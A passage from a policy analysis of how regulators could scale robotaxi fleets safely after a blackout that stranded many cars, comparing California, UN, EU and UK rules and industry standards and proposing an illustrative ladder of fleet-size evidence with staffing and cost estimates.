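Koopman's demand for proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake goes beyond the California rules. Proof in the strongest sense is impossible, because nobody can observe enough earthquakes to measure a failure rate and a simulation covers only the damage its designers thought of. A company could also object that no regulator asks human taxi drivers for comparable proof.

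But taxi drivers do not share one control centre, and most can move their cars without a mobile network. A company can also prove several parts of the claim separately, using the tests of lost connections, remote assistance and hotlines described earlier. A fleet that fails any of these tests isn't ready, though passing them all would not prove that it can cope with every earthquake.

The DMV could ask for the results under its existing rules when a company next applies to expand. Companies already have to describe how they test their incident plans, and the DMV can request any further information it needs to assess safety.

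After the blackout, Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University who has advised NHTSA, called for government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for when they fail. Waymo's filing describes a team of incident managers on duty around the clock, with a combined 100 years of experience in public safety, and more than 100 other specialists on call. They can coordinate a response, but the filing does not specify whether they can answer requests from cars.

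How much a backup helps depends on the failure. A second centre with its own power and network protects against the loss of the first. A second centre would also have helped in December if its agents had joined those at the first. Extra agents can't help cars that have lost their own connection, so a rule on backup staff should also require a test of what the cars do when no agent responds.

### UN, EU and UK rules and voluntary standards

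Rules elsewhere describe the safety of a single car in more technical detail than California's do, but they offer little more on fleets:

| Rule or standard | Degraded inputs | Common-cause failure | Fleet size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | Car must detect a loss of sensing range and compensate, for example by slowing down | Part of the safety analysis of the vehicle | No threshold |
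| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | Car must recognise faults and the limits of its ODD | Part of the safety analysis of the vehicle | Small series as adopted: up to 1,500 passenger cars of one type a year |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to detailed rules | Left to detailed rules | No threshold in the Act |
| UL 4600, a safety-case standard | Safety case must address them | Safety case must address it | No numerical threshold |
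| ISO 34502 and 34503, on test scenarios and ODDs | Scenarios include disturbances to perception | No set failure rate | Scenarios centre on one automated vehicle |

The UN regulation applies to systems that steer and brake on motorways while a person remains available to take over, so it covers a simpler case than a robotaxi. It requires these systems to detect reduced sensing range, which is close to what NHTSA is investigating at Tesla. A broader draft UN regulation for automated driving would require manufacturers to have a safety case, a safety management system and a programme for monitoring cars in service.

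The EU rule's limit of 1,500 cars, which the European Commission has planned to relax, restricts how fast one type can spread but not where the cars go, so a company could put all of them in one city. The rule also sets an indicative target of one death in ten million hours of operation. A company would need 30 million hours without a death to confirm that rate from driving alone, by the rule of three. At 16 hours a day, 4,000 cars would take about 15 months, and 50 cars would take more than a century.

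Britain's Act instead sets a general standard that automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and ministers fill in the details through further rules. Its permits for passenger services come closest to addressing a city's concerns, because the authorities that grant them consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that a service is likely to affect. They can also attach conditions, which could include a limit on fleet size or an exercise.

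UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, lists many subjects that a safety case must address or justify leaving out. It is the most explicit of the five on common causes of failure, such as two sensors sharing a power supply. It doesn't prescribe a mileage or a pass mark, so two companies can both follow it with very different amounts of testing. The ISO standards help engineers describe conditions and build scenarios from them, such as a car cutting in during fog. The results would be comparable between companies that used the same settings. But none of the five sets a numerical standard for a test in which hundreds of cars request assistance at once.

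### A worked ladder from 50 to 4,000 cars

The following ladder is a synthesis of the evidence in the earlier sections. No regulator has adopted it, and its thresholds are illustrative. Each column gives what a company would show before it reached that size:

| Evidence | 50 cars in one district | 800 cars in one city | 4,000 cars in several cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conditions: separate encounters without a failure | 29 of each kind | 59 of each kind | 299 of each kind |
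| Largest simultaneous fault tested | All 50 lose their connection | All 800 meet dark signals on a congested network | A software or server fault reaches every city |
| Support capacity | 10 available agents | 160, or 26 if cars seldom need help | 800, or 130 if cars seldom need help |
| Recovery within two hours | 4 cars, 1 crew | 61 cars, 16 crews | 304 cars, 76 crews across the cities |
| Stopping rule | Pause after any car blocks an emergency vehicle | Stop new trips when answers take over two minutes | Withdraw a software release when the same serious fault appears in two cities |

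The encounters in the first row could be construction zones, flooded streets or periods of dense fog. At 95% confidence, 29 encounters without a failure show that the failure rate is below 10%, 59 show that it is below 5%, and 299 show that it is below 1%. Ten cars that pass the same closure on one evening count as one encounter. The first 29 encounters should take place on a closed track or with a specialist behind the wheel, since a 10% failure rate would be far too high for cars without a specialist. For rare events such as blackouts, the company would have to use exercises and simulations, and disclose that it had done so.

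In the queue model, with the same assumptions as before, one agent for every five affected cars keeps the wait to one minute and the whole stop to two. That means 160 agents for 800 cars, compared with about 19 at Waymo's February ratio. If the cars drive for 30 minutes between requests, 26 agents can keep up, apart from short waits when requests bunch together. A company could therefore hire more agents or make its cars request help less often, but if it did the latter, it would have to show that the cars still cross dark junctions safely.

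The recovery figures assume that a crew takes half an hour per car and that the same share of cars need a crew as in the blackout, when there were about 63 retrievals for 829 cars. If a software fault left all 4,000 cars unable to move, clearing them in two hours would take 1,000 crews, which no company will keep on standby. At this size, the company has to prevent the whole fleet from stopping in traffic. It could install each release on 5% of its cars first, so that a new fault would reach only 200 of them. It could also show that a car can leave its lane after the main driving software fails.

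Under the second stopping rule, Waymo would probably have stopped new trips in December soon after 5 pm, when answers began to slow, instead of at 5:55. Passengers already riding could still have finished their trips. A company should also return to the previous step if its cars block fire engines from a street for longer than a limit agreed with the city, and stay there until it has repeated the failed test.

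### Costs and practical objections

Support staff would be the largest expense. Raising the number of available agents for 800 cars from 19 to 160 adds 141 posts. Filling them around the clock takes about 590 people for one city, since a week has 168 hours and each person works 40. Most would have little to do on an ordinary day. On-call staff would cost less, but they might live in the area that has lost power. This expense is a strong reason to let companies meet the requirement by reducing how often their cars ask for help.

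Delay may also lead to more deaths and serious injuries. By Waymo's figures, over 271.3 million miles its cars were involved in about 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have been. If that advantage is real and each robotaxi mile replaces one driven by a person, holding a fleet at 800 cars instead of 4,000 for three months would mean about 11 more such crashes. A regulator should weigh this against the harm from a blocked city, which nobody has measured. Delay would lead to fewer extra crashes if some robotaxi trips replace public transport, or if the company does most of the tests while it is still at the previous step.

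Steven Greenhut complains more generally in R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026) that the state's permitting is slow and bureaucratic. The August approval gives him some support. Waymo filed its request in January, and the CPUC suspended it at one point, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). Another layer of review could lengthen such waits, but fixed tests with published pass marks might shorten them, because a company could check in advance whether it would pass.

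A company needs 299 encounters without failure to show a failure rate below 1%, but about 470 if one failure occurs. This might tempt the company to classify a bad encounter as something else, so an outside reviewer would have to see the recordings. Some conditions are also too rare in a given city to produce even 29 encounters. The company could then use evidence from other cities if the road layout and software were similar, or keep its cars off the streets in those conditions.

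Fixed steps at 50, 800 and 4,000 cars are also somewhat arbitrary. Eight hundred cars spread over Los Angeles County are less likely to block one another than 300 in central San Francisco. A better trigger would be the largest number of cars that one event could stop in the same area, which a company can calculate from hourly records of its cars' locations. Regulators could start with fleet size because it is easy to check, then switch to the number of cars one event could stop once companies report the data.
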